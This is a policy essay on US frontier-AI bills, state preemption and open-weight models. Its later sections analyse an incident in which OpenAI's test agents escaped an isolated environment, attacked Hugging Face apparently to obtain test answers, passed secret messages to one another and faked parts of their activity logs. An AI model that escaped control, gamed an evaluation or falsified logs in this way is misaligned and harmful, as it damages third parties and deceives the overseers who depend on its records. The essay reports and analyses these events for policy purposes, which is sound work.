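More than 100 organisations signed a joint letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. They included the digital-rights groups Access Now, Fight for the Future and Demand Progress Action, along with unions, children's groups and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety organisation. The signers called transparency from the largest developers "worth doing" but urged Congress to reject the draft because it would override state laws. They wanted a federal minimum that states could build on. They also feared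 that companies would challenge almost any state AI law as a rule about development, and that state attorneys general with small budgets would give up.

This letter is the clearest evidence that digital-rights groups will reject disclosure rules they could otherwise accept if those rules come with the overriding of state laws. It also shows that opposition to such preemption is a poor basis for a lasting coalition. The signers complained that the draft would not make any company "keep a dangerous product off the market", while open-source critics of SB 1047 feared a law that could do that.

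The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, opposed the draft on similar grounds, warning that it would block state rules on privacy, discrimination and AI safety. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed preemption.

Most safety groups that commented also liked the draft's duties but disliked that it would override state laws. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and favoured its audits, but said the draft did not justify overriding state laws. Encode had worked with Demand Progress, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation to gather petitions against preemption. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged.

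Safety groups opposed the compromise because of preemption, and some business groups opposed the duties it offered in exchange. NetChoice, which had fought the RAISE Act partly because of the patchwork of state laws, objected that the draft's audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets.

### The case for one national rule

Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, argues that inconsistent state rules hurt startups most because large companies can absorb the cost. This objection is reasonable against state AI laws that apply to businesses of any size, but weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which closely resemble each other and put most of their duties on a few rich companies.

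Open-weight developers have their own, better argument for overriding state laws. A company with a closed model can refuse customers in New York, but nobody can keep a downloadable file out of the state. The strictest state could therefore decide in practice what open-weight developers release everywhere.

Bullock argues that the federal government is better able to write detailed regulations, because the Commerce Department has decades of experience doing so, far more than a state agency has. His example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework with only a cursory description of its safety practices. California has no realistic way to demand more, whereas the federal draft would have let the department set a minimum quality for such documents.

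He also points out that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public until the government lifted the controls around the end of the month. Without a statute, officials may keep improvising in this way, without giving the company a hearing. People who fear arbitrary power over open models therefore have reason to want rules that govern how officials use it.

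The strongest reply is that Congress rarely revisits a compromise. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and in July 2026 Illinois added independent audits to California's approach. Preemption would block whatever further rules states might develop by 2029, when AI may be much more dangerous.

Bullock proposed "one-to-one" preemption, under which Congress would override only the state duties it replaced with federal ones. He predicted that most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral.

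### The narrower bill

Obernolte and Trahan largely took this route in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the bill would preempt only state requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state laws that protect minors or govern how people use AI. Only developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years would face an annual audit, and those that spend at least $10 billion would need continuous assessment by a licensed verifier.

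Several safety advocates changed their minds. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Bullock called it the best AI safety bill yet introduced anywhere. Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a press release in which Lori Trahan's office collected praise for the bill. Even in that release, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

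Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode's former ally, was less satisfied. It objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would start immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. The bill also omits the three-year limit on preemption and the whistleblower clause that were in the draft. SB 53's whistleblower section might survive, since the summary does not list employee protection among the subjects that states would be barred from regulating.

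Narrowing the clause seems to have won over part of the opposition, though the sponsors improved other provisions at the same time. Industry remained cautious. TechNet, which had opposed SB 53, welcomed the "continued evolution of the conversation" but did not endorse the bill. It is unclear whether Access Now and the other digital-rights signers of the June letter would accept the narrower version.

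### The return of the power to block

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and appeal to a federal court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

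An order could stop an open-weight release but could not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The summary contains no exception for those copies, although the shutdown clause in the final version of SB 1047 had one. Open developers should want that exception in writing before they face such fines. But the Act would make these orders the only federal way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, which could prevent some of the improvisation that Bullock fears.

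Senate negotiators went further, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court, and would override state AI laws. This could revive both of the disputes over SB 1047 for an open developer, which might be held responsible for modified copies and could also lose permission to publish. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the negotiations the most likely route to legislation that year but expected them to be difficult.

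Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had a different bill, which would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Developers could not deploy a covered model unless they took part, so the bill would restrict releases, though it does not appear to override state laws. In September 2026 the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action on AI before the elections, and that Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

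Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would suit open developers better than the Senate draft. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that its evaluators would need no licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that the wording on this was "not precise enough".

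| Proposal | Whistleblower protection | Power to block a model | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | For reports of violations of federal law | None | Overrides laws on development for three years | The FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier AI provisions |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophe | Overrides frontier disclosure, audit and incident rules, with no time limit | In committee, with no sign of a vote |
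| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Not reported | Yes, with a challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws; extent unclear | No sign of a published text |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | None apparent | No deployment without evaluation | No override apparent | No sign of a vote |
| Anthropic's proposal | Not reported | Only through a court | Overrides some; wording under revision | No sign of introduction |

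LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Like the whistleblower bill, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### What open-source groups fought instead

EFF, Mozilla and Hugging Face do not seem to have commented on either House bill. The AI Alliance's position is unclear, and no open-source group appears to have responded publicly to the Senate draft, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill or Anthropic's proposal. The federal bills therefore provide no direct way to compare these groups' views on disclosure with their views on a power to block.

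Their other activity in July 2026 offers an indirect one. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models that month. The Little Tech Association, a new lobby for more than 200 startups, investors and other companies, wrote that a ban would cripple startups that depend on cheap open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face signed Microsoft's letter defending open weights.

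Hugging Face and Mozilla also joined an alliance to build open security tools, days after Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Hugging Face had a particular reason to notice the bill, because one of the bill's sponsors cited the escape of the AI system that had just broken into the company's platform. These organisations were thus following AI policy in Washington closely, and chose to defend access to open models while leaving the disclosure bill alone.

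This fits the view that they object more to release restrictions than to disclosure. But they also seem not to have opposed the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, so they don't oppose every power to block models. A ban on Chinese models would have hurt people who use those models now, whereas the emergency orders would matter only if a model seemed about to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic did not sign the letter defending open weights. Lau and colleagues report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a categorical ban on open-weight models but wanted mandatory safety tests for every "sufficiently capable" model, open or closed. An open developer could carry out such a test before release without having to control what users did with the model afterwards. A rule against publishing models that failed the test would be a much greater threat to that developer.

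## Are these measures strong enough to be worth agreeing on?

Open-source critics may have left SB 53 alone because it requires so little. If so, the two sides could easily agree on laws like it, but those laws would protect hardly anyone. In July 2025, an analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "light-touch" and noted that it prescribed no particular standards. Lawmakers then weakened it further by dropping several provisions, including proposed audits. The law's first serious test came a year later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

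### Was the attack a critical safety incident?

While measuring how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated computing environment. Agents running on those models reached the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

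*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. It rules out the three that require actual harm, which leaves only deception by a model against its developer.

The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is too broad. In July, when Arnold and Llerena were writing, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had left each other secret messages and that they had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like deception.

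The law also requires that the deception show materially greater catastrophic risk, which is harder to judge. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition the least likely to be met, because the attack did limited financial damage and was far from causing mass casualties. But the condition concerns what the deception shows about future risk. Hundreds of agents had just escaped their developer's control and attacked another company without human direction, so a regulator could reasonably have wanted a report.

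California's regulator disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood Research published their findings after he spoke, and there is no sign that his office has since reconsidered.

The state would have learned little from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen earlier warnings. SB 53 does not require a report to include any of this.

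### What came out anyway

| When, in 2026 | What became public | How |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI announced it |
| Late August | About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood Research reported it, using access that OpenAI granted |
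| By September | OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The Attorney General reported what OpenAI had told his office |

OpenAI announced its role sooner than SB 53's 15-day deadline would probably have required. This is weak evidence that companies will disclose serious incidents without a law, because Hugging Face had already gone public. OpenAI's other incidents are a better test. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more, and the rest stayed hidden until the state investigated, though some of those may have been minor.

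The outside investigation had limits too. Mission Local reports that OpenAI confined it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. A company can set such terms when it invites investigators in, which is a good argument for legally required audits.

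Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. The incident also had to increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that the attack qualified. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the bill's audits and safety duties could have helped prevent such incidents, which is plausible but impossible to check. The ban on dangerous releases would have made no difference, because OpenAI had not released the most capable model involved and was running the agents itself.

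### What Hugging Face and OpenAI asked for

Hugging Face had signed the August 2024 letter against SB 1047, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had spoken out against any US policy that would restrict open models on safety grounds, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* reports that after the attack he called for a new legal requirement for companies to disclose cyberattacks by their agents and publish the agents' "traces", which record what engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents then did.

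This is the clearest support for a disclosure duty from the head of any organisation that signed that letter, and it goes well beyond SB 53. But he did not endorse a particular bill, and he spoke as the victim of a company whose leading models are closed. His proposal also puts the duty on whoever runs the agents. Someone who only publishes weights would have nothing to disclose, because they have no traces of what others do with them.

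Delangue still opposed blocking releases. Benzinga's *Hugging Face CEO Calls for Mandatory Disclosure of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes his reason: "These problems happened on unreleased models." This is a good argument against treating release as the only danger, but it doesn't show that release is safe. A model that can do this much harm by accident could do more if someone used it to cause harm deliberately.

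Hugging Face also had a practical reason to value open models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. The legislature had only days left in its session and does not seem to have acted.

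OpenAI's proposal would make SB 53 considerably stronger without imposing anything open-source critics have complained about. A developer has complete control over a model it is still training, whether or not it later publishes the weights. Arnold and Llerena also want reporting to shift towards models the public cannot yet use, because those are often the most capable and may run with the fewest safeguards.

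### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 did not stop California from acting. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month and sued on 16 November. The complaint's caption names the state's unfair-competition law and its public-nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares. The caption does not name SB 53.

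The complaint's two main accusations are that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped, and that it misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations in court. Its spokesperson said the suit singled out one company over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

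Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money and profits gained from them, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A single fine under SB 53 can reach $1 million, 400 times as much. Bonta's penalties could still add up to a large sum, because a company that deceives many customers may commit many violations. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders probably matter more than the penalties.

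So a state can at least sue a frontier developer under existing law, without an AI statute. Florida also sued OpenAI in June over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The California case also shows how disclosure can support liability, because it is easier to accuse a company of deception if it has published promises about safety. The figure of 80 incidents came out through the subpoena, not through SB 53's reporting rule.

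The accusations concern OpenAI's own tests and statements, so they mostly fit the narrow kind of liability that open-source critics could accept. The public nuisance claim is more worrying for open developers, because a judge can order a defendant to stop the nuisance. If courts accept that developing a risky model without adequate safeguards endangers the public enough to be a nuisance, an attorney general could use the same theory to ask a judge to block an open release. Old laws that weren't written with open models in mind could then restrict publication more than SB 53 does.

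TechSpot reported that Hugging Face is not suing. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, and for details of the attack that others could study. Liability deters less when victims prefer to negotiate, and a company that depends on good relations with AI developers may well prefer to.

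### Is it wise to start with light measures?

Arnold and Llerena make the best case for starting with disclosure. They argue that watching real incidents can settle factual and political disagreements, and so help bring about better rules. People who doubted in 2024 that an AI system would escape its developer's control now have an example to study. Wiener took a similar view of legislation. He told KQED that he had worked for a "meaningful and impactful" bill that the governor would sign, and that he did not consider the work finished.

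Other states have built on SB 53, New York with faster incident reporting and Illinois with audits. OpenAI, which did not support SB 53 before Newsom signed it, now wants it strengthened. But the evidence behind these newer demands came from the victim, journalists, invited investigators and a subpoena. The reports filed under SB 53 have contributed nothing the public can see, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The argument that disclosure builds a case for stronger rules therefore depends on rules that capture more than SB 53 does.

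The opposite worry is that passing a light law reduces the political will to pass a stronger one. No prominent safety advocate seems to have explicitly made this argument against SB 53, but the response to the attack gives it some support. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about his veto of SB 1047, a spokesperson replied that the question left out his signing of SB 53. A former OpenAI employee told the same newspaper that SB 1047 would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

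That delay resulted more from the veto than from SB 53. Newsom had already rejected the stronger bill, so Wiener's realistic alternative in 2025 was probably no law. The worry applies more strongly to Congress, where a weak federal law might also override stronger state ones.

Open-source critics have the opposite concern, that disclosure is a first step towards licensing. None of the main groups seems to have rejected SB 53 for that reason, but they could point to what safety advocates now say. In a single sentence in Tech Policy Press, the consumer group Public Citizen asked Congress to consider both mandatory incident reporting and "pre-deployment oversight for exceptionally capable models". Wiener and Calvin both told Mission Local that scrapping SB 1047 had been a mistake. In September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly called on frontier companies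 to slow down.

Advocates can't honestly promise never to ask for more, and a promise wouldn't bind the next legislature anyway. But critics can now accept a law limited to a developer's own conduct and still oppose a release restriction later, with better evidence about whether the danger is real. If they refused it, the next rules would be written in a hurry after a worse incident.

### After an open release

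OpenAI still had its models in July, so it could isolate them better, and The Next Web reports that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. If a stranger had carried out the same attack with downloaded weights, the model's developer would have had no way to stop the agents and no logs to publish, so a subpoena to the developer would have revealed little about the attack. When Hugging Face first announced the break-in, it did not know whether the attacker was using an open or a closed model.

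Reports about closed models could still give some warning of open-weight risks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, warns of attacks from open-source models that are only months behind the best closed models. If he is right about the gap, an incident inside a closed laboratory shows what models that anyone can download may soon be able to do. Defenders can use those months to repair their systems if they are told about the incident. This is a strong reason to require reports before anyone is hurt, and it would make disclosure more useful against open-weight risks than its timing suggests.

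A developer can still release its next model after a warning, though. SB 53 lets it publish its transparency report at the same time as the weights, which is too late for outsiders to persuade it to wait. Legislators could require the report a few weeks earlier without giving an official the power to forbid the release. Open-source groups might still object to the delay as a restriction, but it would not make the developer responsible for what strangers do with the model.

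Release restrictions also have limits. Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because many open models are already available, many of them from overseas. A Californian ban could not recall those copies, but it might keep a more dangerous model from being released, which neither a report nor a lawsuit can guarantee. How much that matters depends on the first serious accident with an open model. If it resembles the attack on Hugging Face, people can learn from it and tighten the rules. Someone who expects a pandemic has good reason to think that light measures will come too late.
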